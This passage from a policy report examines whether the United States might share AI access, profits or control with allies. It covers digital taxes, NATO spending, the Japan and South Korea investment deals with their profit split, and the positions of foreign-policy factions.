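America First politicians can reasonably answer most of this by pointing out that ASML, TSMC and Samsung sold their products at a profit, and that a supplier who has been paid does not own what the customer builds. Google also paid DeepMind's shareholders. ASML depends on American technology too, since its subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for its best machines. Allied contributions therefore do not entitle the Netherlands or South Korea to a share of OpenAI's profits. But they weaken the idea that access is a favour, because American companies could not train their next models without goods that allied governments can restrict.

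SoftBank's position is stronger because it took a financial risk on a frontier developer. Anyone who thinks payment creates a claim should accept SoftBank's claim to a return.

European governments have given Washington some of the cooperation it asked for without getting much in return. In late June 2026 the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals, but American controls still kept them from Anthropic's newest models, Axios noted. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would join such schemes, work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

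### Do allied rules and taxes justify a price?

France and Britain tax some of the revenue of large digital firms, including American ones, and the EU can fine platforms heavily for breaking its content rules. Trump says these measures discriminate against American companies and spare Chinese ones. The day after his August 2025 post, the European Commission replied that regulating economic activity on its own territory was its "sovereign right", according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025). In July 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Axios that EU legislation was still "not up for negotiation", although an EU delegation was in the United States to prepare a dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity.

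Foreign taxes and regulation don't appear to explain the restrictions on AI, though a government may reasonably refuse favours to a country that taxes its companies. Japan has no digital services tax, and its 2025 AI law carries no fines, yet Japanese users lost access to Fable 5 at the same time as French users.

Trump's treatment of France also suggests that he kept the two disputes apart. Human Events reported on 15 June 2026, three days into the controls, that he was threatening a 100% tariff on French wine unless Macron ended the digital tax. No one has reported that he offered to restore French access to the models in return for ending the tax.

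The demand for light regulation has also become harder to defend. In Paris, Vance urged other countries to follow the American example. By mid-2026 Washington had delayed or withdrawn several American models under what Axios called "an ad-hoc licensing regime". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help shape such controls so that everyone applies similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

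### Does defence spending bear on AI?

The complaint about defence budgets was fair for a long time. When NATO members set a target of 2% of GDP in 2014, only the United States, Britain and Greece met it. At their June 2025 summit in The Hague, they agreed to reach 5% by 2035. The 5% consists of 3.5% for core military needs, such as troops and ammunition, and 1.5% for related investment in infrastructure, cybersecurity and the defence industry, according to HSToday's *Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy*.

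NATO estimates that every member with armed forces spent at least 2% of GDP on defense in 2025, but only Poland, Lithuania and Latvia spent more than 3.5%. The United States spent a little over 3%. Spain's government said it could meet its military obligations by spending much less than the new target. The pledge does not apply to Japan, South Korea or Australia, which are not in NATO. Of the countries most important to the chip supply chain, it covers the Netherlands and Germany but not Japan or South Korea.

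One could argue that allies owe the United States for the money they saved under its protection, and that it may collect the debt in any form, including through the price of AI. Trade negotiators often link unrelated issues. American protection of Japan and South Korea also keeps the factories that supply AI companies running.

As a matter of fairness, America's defense of its allies is a weak reason to charge them more for AI. American taxpayers paid for the troops in Germany, but if Germany paid more for Claude, the money would go to Anthropic, whose models investors funded. Any debt for that defense would also have no agreed size, so an ally could not know when it had paid it off.

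The administration has not tied access to defence spending in practice either. Poland spends a larger share of its economy on defence than the United States does, so it should have been among the first to get access in June 2026. Lutnick's directive cut off Polish users along with those of other allies. The later list of trusted organisations gave no reported preference to allies that had raised their defence budgets.

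The Hague pledge could still have a modest effect on AI. Part of the 1.5% covers cybersecurity, so an ally might be able to count spending on American models that protect its power grid or hospitals. Buying more American AI would then help it meet America's demand that allies spend more on defence.

In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *FPRI Experts React* (2025), Nikolas Gvosdev says he thinks the strategy shows that the administration has dropped the earlier aim of leading a community of democracies and now organises its partnerships around what he calls "geo-technology". If he is right, an ally's factories and minerals may matter more to Washington than its defence budget.

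### Must a country pay to have a claim?

The argument that allies have no claim because they did not pay is more convincing for profits than for control. People have no general right to the earnings of a foreign company in which they hold no shares. But governments often control products they did not pay to develop. European regulators decide whether a Boeing airliner may carry passengers in Europe, because Europeans would die if it crashed. An ally could make the same argument about a model that might help criminals attack its banks. This would justify a say over the model's use on the ally's own territory, which is much less than a veto over its development in California.

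Allies can also take some of the profits without American consent by taxing AI companies' local sales. Digital services taxes already do this to other American technology firms, so Trump's campaign against those taxes is partly a fight over gain-sharing, though neither side uses the term.

### The rival claim at home

Any American politician who proposed sharing AI profits with allies would have to explain why Americans should not get the money first. Vance said in Paris that the administration would "always center American workers" in its AI policy. He also said that governments and businesses had an obligation to empower workers "all over the world", but he proposed no way to share the gains with them.

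Proposals to share the gains from AI with Americans have come from both Congress and the AI industry. In September 2025 Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund, paid for by AI companies, to train workers and build infrastructure. The next month Senator Bernie Sanders's staff called for a tax on large companies that automate jobs and for profit-sharing with employees. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth.

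The Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and it has sought a share of the revenue from Nvidia's chip sales to China. A tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 gives $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028, to be invested in funds that mostly hold US shares. Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft now make up a large part of the American stock market, so the money will partly be invested in AI companies, although the accounts are not an AI policy.

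None of these plans would pay an allied government or its citizens. Sanders's proposal might benefit a Canadian engineer employed by an American company, but it would not benefit Canada. Even Kelly, who signed the August 2026 letter defending allied access, proposes a fund that would spend the AI companies' money on Americans.

The domestic proposals also weaken the argument that people must pay to have a claim, because most Americans never invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. Sanders thinks workers deserve a share because they may lose their jobs to automation, and OpenAI's fund would pay people because they are citizens. By Sanders's reasoning, a translator in Lisbon who loses her work to an American model has as good a case as one in Ohio. If the claim depends on citizenship, she has no case, even if Portugal spends more on defence.

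Foreigners can still share in the profits by buying stock in American AI companies. Trump complained to Axios that Britain buys energy from Norway, which he said has $3 trillion "sitting in the bank". Norway's oil fund is among the larger shareholders in Nvidia and Microsoft, so Norwegians already earn money from American AI. A new federal tax on AI profits would slightly reduce those earnings and give the revenue to Americans.

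## How did the tariff and alliance disputes of 2025 and 2026 change the terms of partnership?

In 2025 Trump set a price for access to the American market, though he never set one for AI. He announced high tariffs on allies' goods, then lowered them for governments that promised investment in the United States. Japan and South Korea each faced 25% and settled at 15%. The European Union, which he had threatened with 30%, settled at 15% on most goods. Together, the three pledged $1.5 trillion in investment.

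| | Japan | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | $550 billion | $350 billion, including $150 billion for shipbuilding | $600 billion |
| Who supplies the money | A state bank, and commercial banks with state guarantees | The government and Korean companies | Private companies |
| Who chooses the projects | Trump | An investment committee, with a Korean test of commercial viability | The companies |
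| Timetable | By 19 January 2029 | At most $20 billion a year | By the end of 2028 |
| Progress by late 2026 | About $11 billion in loans agreed | $2.4 billion paid | No central fund to measure |

The European pledge is the least binding. The European Commission cannot order companies to invest, so the $600 billion is a forecast of what they will do. The deal also commits the EU to buying American chips, according to *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026).

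South Korea finished its negotiations after Japan and got gentler terms. Under the yearly limit reported by The Korea Times (2025), paying the $200 billion it promised in cash would take at least ten years, continuing long after Trump leaves office. Seoul can ask to change the timing if the payments unsettle its currency, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*. South Korea's industry minister says all profits from the shipbuilding money will go to Korean companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Memorandum of Understanding on US-Korea Strategic Investment*.

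### Japan's right to refuse

The *Memorandum of Understanding* from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat sets out the terms for Japan's investments. Lutnick and the Japanese negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, signed it on 4 September 2025. A committee chaired by the US commerce secretary consults a second committee, with members from both countries, and then recommends projects to Trump. After he selects a project, Japan has at least 45 business days to send the dollars. Lutnick told CNBC that the president had "complete discretion on where these investments go", according to The Japan Times (2025).

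Japan may refuse to fund a project, but Trump can then raise tariffs on Japanese goods to any rate he chooses. Japan also loses the interest portion of its repayments until the United States has collected an extra amount equal to the sum Japan withheld. CSIS's *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal* describes this as forfeiting Japan's distributions, which slightly overstates the loss, because Japan would still receive instalments of its principal.

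The memorandum between the United States and Japan creates no legal obligations, and either government can end it by written notice. Japan therefore depends on Trump's goodwill to keep the 15% tariff rate. The United States has said only that it "does not intend" to raise the rate while Japan keeps paying.

### The 90/10 split

A US-run company holds each investment and splits the cash it earns equally between the two countries until Japan has recovered its money with interest. After that, the United States takes 90% and Japan 10%.

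Suppose Japan puts $10 billion, at an agreed interest rate of 4%, into a factory that earns $2 billion in cash a year for 20 years. After 13 years of equal shares, Japan has recovered its $10 billion and about $3 billion in interest.

| Period | Japan receives | United States receives |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 13 | $1 billion a year | $1 billion a year |
| Years 14 to 20 | $0.2 billion a year | $1.8 billion a year |
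| All 20 years | $14.4 billion | $25.6 billion |

Apart from interest, Japan's share of the profit is the $1.4 billion it receives in the last seven years. The United States contributes no cash but offers land, water, power and faster permits where it can.

The appendix's wording also allows a slightly different calculation, in which the two sides share equally each year only up to that year's interest plus a twentieth of the principal. Anything above that amount would be split 90/10 at once. Japan would then receive about $15.4 billion over the 20 years, but more of it would come late, so the two versions are worth the same at a 4% discount rate.

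A factory that earns 20% of its cost every year is unusually profitable. If it earned $1 billion a year instead, each side would receive $500 million a year throughout. Japan would get back its $10 billion without interest, and the United States would receive $10 billion without having invested.

The St. Louis Fed's *Analyzing Japan's $550 Billion Pledge to Invest in the U.S* (2025) reaches a similar result. Assuming a 10% annual return for 30 years and a 5% discount rate, it finds that each dollar Japan invests is worth 65 to 77 cents to Japan and 77 to 88 cents to the United States. Even at the most favourable interest rate, Japan would need projects returning at least 13% a year to break even. The paper compares the arrangement to a cheap, risky loan because Japan gets no shares.

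Akazawa defended the deal by saying that Japan "will simply be collecting the interest payments" on its loans and fees on its guarantees, as quoted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Have the Japanese turned investment lemons into investment project lemonade?* (2025). That is true if the projects earn enough. In the Japanese Ministry of Finance's *日米政府の戦略的投資イニシアティブ等について* (2025), officials justified the 90% American share by citing what the United States contributes besides money.

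The stronger defence of the deal is the tariff relief. Akazawa says the deal cut Japan's expected tariff bill by more than ¥2 trillion (roughly $13 billion) a year. The St. Louis economists put Japan's loss on a fully invested $550 billion at $127 billion to $191 billion. Savings of that size would cover the loss in ten to fifteen years, but Akazawa negotiated the deal and has an incentive to make the savings look large.

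### What the split implies for sharing AI profits

The memorandum is the clearest recent case of Washington agreeing to a numerical split of profits with an ally. It covers AI, among other sectors, and the president agreed to the split without a new law, at least partly because the capital was Japanese.

The deal with Japan is an awkward precedent for both sides. Japan would pay for these projects in full but keep only a tenth of the later profits, with no ownership or control. That fits badly with the America First argument that a country's claim to a share depends on what it paid. The administration can reply that Japan was also buying lower tariffs, but then the split reflects bargaining power, and an ally that wanted a share of AI profits would gain little by proving that it had contributed.

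The formula also covers only what a project earns. South Korea's first investment is a $22.3 billion gas-fired power complex at Encinal, Texas, which will supply AI data centres, according to Viet Nam News' *South Korea kicks off US investment plan*. Korea will share in the income from the electricity, but it will have no claim on the income from models trained with it and no right to use those models.

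Japan is in a similar position with chips. It plans to put up to $21 billion into two chip plants in New York state owned by the American manufacturer GlobalFoundries. Japanese equipment makers expect orders, but the investor Nori Chiou pointed out that Japan would be financing American capacity without necessarily gaining the advanced technology it wants, according to UA.News' *Japan plans up to $21 billion for two New York chip plants*.

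### What allies have actually paid

By the end of September 2026, Japan's lenders had signed loans of about $11 billion for five projects, with about a third coming from the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation. The total is 8.4% of the expected cost of the seven projects announced and 2% of the full pledge. These figures come from a finance ministry paper described by 春夏冬 (2026) in *対米投資のJBIC事業規模10兆円、財務省が圧縮を論点に 融資承諾は見込み総額の約8.4％*. They count loans agreed, and the sum paid out may be smaller. In the paper, the ministry conceded that lending had not gone as planned and asked whether the state bank needed capacity for another ¥10 trillion of American projects next year.

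Japanese commercial banks hold mostly yen, so lending large sums in dollars for decades is expensive for them. In August Citibank and JPMorgan Chase joined Japan's state bank, JBIC, in a $4.6 billion loan, according to Jiji Press' *JBIC, 2 American Banks to Lend 4.6 B. Dollars for U.S. Projects* (2026), so American banks are lending part of the money Japan promised to bring.

South Korea made its first payment, $2.4 billion, at the start of October 2026. Trump had just announced $200 billion of Korean projects in Texas, in nuclear power and in an Alaskan gas pipeline. Seoul confirmed only the Texas plant as a firm investment, saying that the reactors needed further approval and that it had decided nothing on Alaska. Reuters' *Trump announces $200 billion South Korean investment in US projects* noted that the pipeline could help Dan Sullivan, an Alaskan Republican senator who attended the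 announcement and lost his seat to Mary Peltola five weeks later.

Korea also negotiated a better way of counting losses than Japan did. Korea and the United States share profits equally until Korea has recovered its principal across all projects, according to CNA's *South Korea unveils major energy investment plans in US*. Japan's deal counts each project separately, so Washington can take 90% of the profits from a successful factory while Japan is still losing money on a failed one.

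### The Supreme Court and the tariffs that followed

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on national emergencies, does not let a president impose tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). Trump had used the law to impose "reciprocal" tariffs on almost every trading partner. The decision affected more than $130 billion in tariffs the government had already collected, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

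Japan and South Korea had grounds to reopen their deals, since they had made their pledges partly to escape tariffs that the court now held to be unlawful, but they kept the deals. The ruling did not affect the duties on cars, steel and other goods that Trump had imposed under Section 232, a separate national security law, and cars matter a great deal to both countries.

He also had other powers, and within hours the administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows up to 15% for 150 days unless Congress extends them. By October it was using Section 301, which targets unfair foreign trade practices, to put a 12.5% tariff on South Korean goods over concerns about imports made with forced labour. A second inquiry, into excess industrial capacity in 16 economies, could add more. Korean officials feared that the total would pass the agreed 15%,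 according to The Korea Times' *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (2026).

The Korean case shows that payment has brought little protection. In January Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korea because Seoul had not delivered on its promises, then withdrew the threat, according to a Reuters report carried in FX168财经报社's *美日传大消息！路透：摩根大通等银行拟助力日本5500亿美元对美投资融资* (2026). By October Korea had started paying, and he was threatening to double the tariffs unless it joined the Alaska project.

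### Greenland, NATO and the British technology deal

Trump also used tariffs against allies for reasons unrelated to trade. In January 2026 he threatened to impose extra tariffs on eight European countries, including Denmark, until he got a deal for the United States to buy Greenland. Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, which is a NATO member. He dropped the threat within days, after talks with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte.

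Trump has also threatened to leave NATO, although a 2023 law forbids a president to do so without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. He could more easily stop supplying weapons to Ukraine, which he threatened to do during the war with Iran unless European allies helped reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026), an Al Jazeera report in the Dominican Republic Post.

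The dispute with Britain involved AI most directly. In September 2025 the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement to work together on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Its start depended on progress on their wider trade agreement. In December newspapers reported that the United States had paused the technology deal because it was unhappy with British trade concessions, including on food standards and the digital services tax.

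The pause in Britain's Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States is the best evidence that a trade grievance can hold up cooperation on AI, even with such a close ally. It did not cut off British customers, and pausing a non-binding agreement is a mild penalty. But joint research needs years of steady work, and here it stopped over a dispute about other goods. Japan and South Korea also have non-binding Technology Prosperity Deals, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Input Stories*.

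### Reactions to the midterms

Foreign leaders welcomed the Republican defeat in November 2026 but expected little benefit from it. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Trump had "largely governed by bypassing Congress" and saw no reason for that to change, according to The Standard's *World leaders hope for reset after US midterms*. The Japanese government will keep its investment pledge because Trump can still raise tariffs by executive order, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Keep Investment, Loan Commitment to U.S*.

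Spanish Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez openly celebrated the result. He had refused to let American forces use Spanish bases for the Iran war and had rejected NATO's 5% spending target, and in July Trump had said he wanted no more trade with Spain. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, looked further ahead and saw American politicians emerging who were closer to Norway on climate and foreign policy. Norbert Röttgen, a senior member of Merz's party, thought the result might moderate Trump abroad. Bernd Lange, chair of the European Parliament's trade committee, warned that a weakened Trump might become more aggressive and that American protectionism would outlast him, according to The Daily Beast's *World Leaders Revel in ‘Crumbling’ Trump’s Humiliation*.

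Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said Europe's security and prosperity "must not depend on how people in Kansas or Iowa vote", according to AP's *World leaders who sparred with Trump express relief mixed with caution*. Electing a friendlier Congress or president would not resolve that concern, because the next election could reverse the result.

### Broken trust, or proof that allies will accept less?

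European governments talked of independence from American AI in 2025 and 2026 but kept asking for American models. Their leaders have said that the events of those years destroyed the trust a long AI partnership needs. Macron called the June 2026 ban on foreign use of Anthropic's models "strictly nationalist", and Dex Hunter-Torricke of the Center for Tomorrow told Al Jazeera that allies now found themselves "far too vulnerable" to American technology companies.

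On the other reading, the disputes showed that allies will accept unequal terms. Japan signed a memorandum that lets the American president choose how to invest its money, and has stood by it even after a court ruling and an election weakened Trump. South Korea got better terms but kept paying under new threats.

Japan and South Korea seem to have accepted unequal terms on paper and then moved slowly, which is sensible when their partner may change the terms again. Japan has lent or promised to lend about 2% of its investment pledge, and South Korea has paid less than 1%. Both have kept the right to refuse bad projects.

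Both readings can be right, because they apply to different kinds of sharing. An ally that buys access to a model can stop paying if Washington breaks its word, and it can delay an investment for years. Joint development is harder to leave because, by the time an American president withdrew, the ally would have handed over its data and its engineers' knowledge and could not take them back. Distrust should therefore hurt joint development most, and make allies who agree to it want a binding say.

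American sceptics are likely to draw the opposite lesson. A senator who opposes giving Tokyo a vote over AI can point out that Trump obtained a promise of $550 billion without offering Japan a vote. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because Japan made the promise to avoid a tariff, has so far delivered little of the money, and cannot be forced by a tariff threat to make its engineers share their best work.

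## Which foreign-policy factions would back or resist a partnership?

Republicans who call themselves America First disagree about what allies are for. In *Polarised power* (November 2022), Majda Ruge and Jeremy Shapiro of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, sort them into three "tribes". Restrainers want fewer American commitments abroad, prioritizers want to concentrate limited resources on China, and primacists want American leadership everywhere. Restrainers see allies as "freeloaders", prioritizers see them as "potential assets", and primacists already count them as assets. Prioritizers and primacists both want allies to do more.

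The paper was published the month ChatGPT was released and does not discuss sharing AI. Its most relevant finding is that all three camps favour export controls against China and would expect Europeans to follow. An ally that wants American technology should therefore expect demands about China whichever camp is in charge.

Republicans were less united behind retaliatory tariffs than ECFR reported. In April 2025 Rand Paul, a restrainer, and Mitch McConnell, a primacist, voted with Democrats to end the emergency Trump had declared to justify tariffs on Canada.

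### Who holds office

ECFR placed Vice President Vance near the restrainers when he was a newly elected senator, because he had contrasted aid to Ukraine with neglect of the southern border. The paper called Paul a hardcore restrainer, and his Senate term runs until January 2029. Outside government, the Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes military intervention, makes the restrainers' case to both parties.

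The leading prioritizer is Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief. He was still in office on 1 December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Our Obligation'* (2026). ECFR put Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri in the same camp. Hawley voted against admitting Sweden and Finland to NATO because he thought the United States was overstretched.

The ECFR paper lists Nikki Haley, Mike Pompeo, John Bolton and Mike Pence as primacists, and none of them holds office. It does not mention Senators Roger Wicker and Mitch McConnell, but their records fit the category. In his 2024 plan *21st Century Peace Through Strength*, Wicker proposed raising American defence spending to 5% of GDP. McConnell was the only Republican to vote against Colby's confirmation in 2025, and has long argued that neglecting Europe would weaken America in Asia.

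Both men are losing influence. McConnell did not run again and leaves the Senate in January 2027. Wicker keeps his seat but will lose the chair of the Armed Services Committee when Democrats take control. Before Trump's second term, ECFR's *The Trumpist Manifesto* described primacists as the dominant group among Republicans in Congress. Primacists may still dominate among the party's senators, but those senators will be in the minority.

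### What each camp would probably accept

Few people in these factions have said what they think about sharing AI, so most of the answers below are inferences from their views on alliances and arms.

| | Restrainers | Prioritizers | Primacists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes, as a sale (stated by Vance in Paris) | Yes, with self-reliant allies first (inferred) | Yes, widely (inferred) |
| Part-ownership | Yes, for private investors (inferred) | Yes, after a security review (inferred) | Yes, after a security review (inferred) |
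| Joint development | Rarely (inferred) | Yes, with allies who spend enough (stated for arms, inferred for AI) | Yes, under American command (inferred) |
| Binding say | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Consultation, but no veto (inferred) |
| Gain-sharing | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Perhaps a little, to keep allies close (inferred) |

Restrainers can support selling AI models to allies because a sale doesn't commit the United States to defend the buyer. ECFR sums up their attitude to European sovereignty as "Go with God", which is compatible with selling to Europe. Joint development is harder for them to accept, because a shared military system could draw the United States into an ally's war. Vance's enthusiasm for exports may also come partly from his work in venture capital before he entered politics.

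Restrainers who think presidents go to war too easily might welcome a binding say for allies, such as a rule that a president needs Britain's consent to use a jointly built AI weapon. But no prominent restrainer appears to have made this argument, and Paul's wish to loosen alliances suggests he would oppose such an arrangement.

Prioritizers start from the premise that American resources are limited. In March 2026 Colby told senators that the United States "cannot do everything, everywhere all the time", a line he credited to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. *Statement of The Honorable Elbridge Colby* (Colby, 2026) describes the main task of American forces as defending the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, and calls for wealthy Europeans to lead the conventional defence of Europe.

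A prioritizer who would send missiles to Japan rather than Germany has less reason to treat AI the same way. A missile sent to Germany cannot also go to Japan, but both countries can use the same model, although they may compete for the chips that run it. Europeans with better AI would also need less American help, which is what Colby wants. He told the committee that American industry should arm allies as well as American forces with "the best weaponry". A prioritizer who refused Europeans access would need another reason, such as fear of leaks.

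Scarcity matters more in joint development because joint projects take up engineers' time. Prioritizers would probably favour Asian and Pacific projects, and Colby's own 2025 review of AUKUS left that pact in place.

None of this suggests that Colby would give an ally a vote. In December 2026 he argued that Ukraine's backers should advise it on strategy, disagreeing with Wes Streeting, the British defence secretary, who thought Ukraine should make its own military decisions. "Not only is it our place; it's our obligation," Colby said. If he reasoned the same way about AI, Washington would expect a say in how allies used American models without giving them any say in how Americans built them.

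Primacists would share the most but insist that the United States lead. ECFR describes them as wanting Europeans to become more capable "but remain under US leadership", and as treating international institutions as instruments of American power. NATO's military command is a natural model, since allied officers help run it but the supreme commander in Europe has always been an American. A similar AI project could give allies staff positions, information and a place in meetings while an American made the final decisions.

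### What the two strategy documents offer

The National Security Strategy, dated November 2025 but released by the White House in early December, sets out the president's foreign policy. The National Defense Strategy explains how the military will support it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's National Security Strategy Veers Inward in Telling Shift* (2025), the National Security Strategy attacked allies as often as traditional foes.

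No single faction wrote all of the 2025 National Security Strategy. The restrainers' influence shows in its "predisposition to non-interventionism" and its rejection of global domination as an American aim. Its passages on burden-sharing, including the offer to share technology with countries that do more for security in their own regions, are closer to the prioritizers' views.

But one of the five core interests abroad that the White House lists is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, "drive the world forward". That is a primacist ambition, even if the rest of the document disclaims primacy, and it leaves allies little room to help write the standards.

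The strategy's section on sovereignty comes closest to addressing whether allies could have a binding say. It promises that the United States will chart its own course "free of outside interference" and resist "sovereignty-sapping" transnational organisations. The passage concerns international bodies and foreign lobbying rather than AI, and a president could argue that a veto he had freely granted was not interference. Opponents of an allied veto could still quote the passage.

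The strategy is more favourable to giving partners access. It proposes to offer them high-tech cooperation, defence purchases and access to American capital markets in order to "tip decisions in our favor". It cites Trump's May 2025 visit to the Gulf, where he won support for American AI, as a success and calls for America to "similarly enlist" European and Asian allies. This approach treats technology as a way to win customers and political support, which fits the investors discussed below better than any of ECFR's factions.

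The section on Europe raises a doubt that none of the three factions' views explains. It says migration and falling birth rates may leave some European countries unrecognisable within 20 years, and that it is "far from obvious" that they will be strong enough to remain reliable allies. An official who believed this would hesitate to start a long joint project with those countries, however much they spent on defence. But the same section calls Europe strategically vital and praises its scientific research, so an official could also cite it in favour of a partnership.

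The second document, the Pentagon's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (Department of War, 2026), is more consistent. An editor at Small Wars Journal (2026) called it "Colby-HEAVY", after another writer had described the first as "Colby-lite". It promises to favour "model allies" that spend enough and visibly do more in their regions, with rewards including arms sales, joint work between defence industries and intelligence-sharing. AI is not among the listed rewards, but it appears elsewhere in the document as a means of expanding American arms production.

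The strategy names Israel as a model ally, although Israel has no mutual defence treaty with the United States. A country's conduct may therefore matter more than its formal status. The strategy does not name Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips.

This document is more favourable to Europeans than the stereotype of a prioritizer suggests. The Department of War tells them to concentrate on their own continent, but it also wants more transatlantic industrial cooperation and lower barriers to defence trade, both of which could help a joint AI project.

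Analysts disagree about how much US defense strategy has changed. Lee, in *The US National Defense Strategy*, sees a much smaller American role in the world and a move towards the Western Hemisphere. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* finds more continuity, since the Pentagon still plans for two conflicts, though it now expects allies to handle the second. On either reading, allies take on work that Americans used to do, so they could fairly ask for the tools to do it.

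The strategy does not tell allies what technology, if any, they would get for reaching the spending target. An expert at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, complained that the strategy names no consequences for allies who spend too little, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

### Investors and China hawks

Technology investors want the world to run on American chips and models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025, measured success in the AI race largely by market share. Investors like him, who also need foreign capital, are probably the strongest supporters of giving allies access. But a foreign veto could delay their products, and they would probably resist gain-sharing more than any other faction because it would come out of their profits.

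China hawks in both parties ask whether an ally might let technology reach Beijing. They overlap with prioritizers, but the two groups can disagree. The Department of War says its goal is not to "strangle" China, while many hawks want to hold back China's AI industry by denying it chips and the machines that make them. That requires cooperation from the Dutch and Japanese governments, which control exports of much of the machinery, so hawks have a stronger reason than most Republicans to offer allies something in return. They would also be the first to cut off an ally that leaked technology.

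### The Democrats

ECFR's *Brace yourself*, written before the 2024 election, found three tribes among Democrats as well as three among Republicans. The parties agreed on rivalry with China, protecting domestic manufacturing and securing strategic technologies, but disagreed about alliances. On AI, sorting Democrats by what they want from a partnership is more useful than sorting them by tribe.

Internationalists, such as Senators Christopher Coons and Mark Warner, think alliances make America stronger. In their August 2026 letter, they defended reliable access for allies. They are the Democrats most likely to support joint development, though even they have not proposed an allied veto.

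Anti-war Democrats share some of the restrainers' instincts, and the election encouraged them. Exit polls found that 62% of voters thought it wrong to use force against Iran, and 74% called the war a major or crucial factor in their vote, according to Responsible Statecraft's *‘It’s the war, stupid’* (2026). The Quincy Institute, which publishes the magazine, could be expected to emphasize the war, but other polls cited in the article also ranked Iran among voters' main concerns. These Democrats might support letting hospitals abroad use American models but oppose joint work on weapons.

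The labour left, led by Senator Bernie Sanders and allied with trade unions, cares most about jobs and wages. Its profit-sharing plans make it a rival to any ally seeking the same money. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic leaders on the tax-writing committees have made taxing AI and data centres a priority. An AI tax is the most plausible source of money for gain-sharing, but foreign governments would be the last to receive any of it.

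From January, Democrats of all three kinds will run the committees. Internationalists could use hearings to ask why officials cut off allies in June, or could add money for joint research to the defence budget. WilmerHale also expects Congress to examine the staffing and independence of the government's AI testing centre (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). If American testers go first, a better-staffed centre could shorten the wait for allies.

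However, much of the planned scrutiny would make exports harder. Democrats have already opened an investigation into the Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to China, WilmerHale reports, and will probably ask how the department stops buyers from reselling chips. Chip export controls are among the AI measures most likely to pass, according to National Law Review, and a bill to give American buyers priority for chips has bipartisan support. Such rules target China, but allied buyers may also face more paperwork.

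Democratic officials in the Biden administration valued alliances, but they still ranked allies by how far they trusted each one with chips. The administration's January 2025 chip rule left Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, off the list of countries with easy access.

The new majority's incoming senators from Republican-leaning states will also press for early results on the cost of living, according to Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026). Rebecca Lissner of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks efforts to restore American leadership will keep public support only if voters feel their household concerns come first. By that standard, a senator from Kansas could defend selling AI to Japan more easily than paying Japan a share of the profits.

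### Does Trump follow any faction?

The strongest objection to this division into factions is that Trump decides case by case. ECFR acknowledged in 2022 that his inconsistency let every faction imagine he belonged to it. In his first term he threatened to leave NATO and to intervene in Iran, and did neither.

The Iran war supports the objection. Of the factions ECFR identifies, only the primacists were ready to use force against Iran. The National Security Strategy, dated November 2025, declared that the days when the Middle East dominated American foreign policy were over. Trump went to war with Iran in February 2026, although his vice president was a restrainer and his Pentagon policy chief a prioritizer.

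Askola (2026), in *Elbridge Colby's Policy Is a Disaster*, argues that the war tied down three aircraft carrier groups and ruined Colby's plan to concentrate on Asia. Askola is a hostile commentator and may exaggerate the damage, and Colby has denied that the war strained American stockpiles (Chavez, *Colby pushes back on dwindling stockpile reports amid Southeast Asia tour*, 2026). But the war plainly contradicted the published priorities, and by September senators of both parties were accusing Colby of being opaque about them (PBS News, *Bipartisan criticism from senators about Pentagon briefing on U.S. defense strategy*, 2026).

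The factional scheme also does little to explain the AI restrictions of June 2026. A prioritizer would have spared Japan, a primacist would have exempted close allies, and a restrainer would have had little reason to stop a sale, but Lutnick's directive cut off everyone. It came closest to the China hawks' position, since he cited the risk that the models would reach Chinese military intelligence. He later lifted the controls for all countries, so their removal did not follow factional lines either.

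Slower decisions follow factional lines more closely. Prioritizers and restrainers both wanted fewer American troops in Europe, and the administration has confirmed cuts on NATO's borders with Ukraine, according to Toropin and Bonnell (2026). Troop reductions and defence budgets take months of work by officials such as Colby, whose views are known, whereas Lutnick needed only a letter to cut off a model. An ally should therefore be able to learn more from the factions about its chances in joint development, which needs years of funding and licences, than about whether it will have access next month.

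These factions should also matter more in the Senate, where no president can decide alone and members have long voting records. Republican resistance to giving allies a binding say is easy to predict, because none of the party's camps appears ready to grant a veto. Trump's unpredictability could matter on this question only if he wanted to grant one, and he would then have to persuade senators from every camp.

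## How has Congress treated allies' access to strategic technology?

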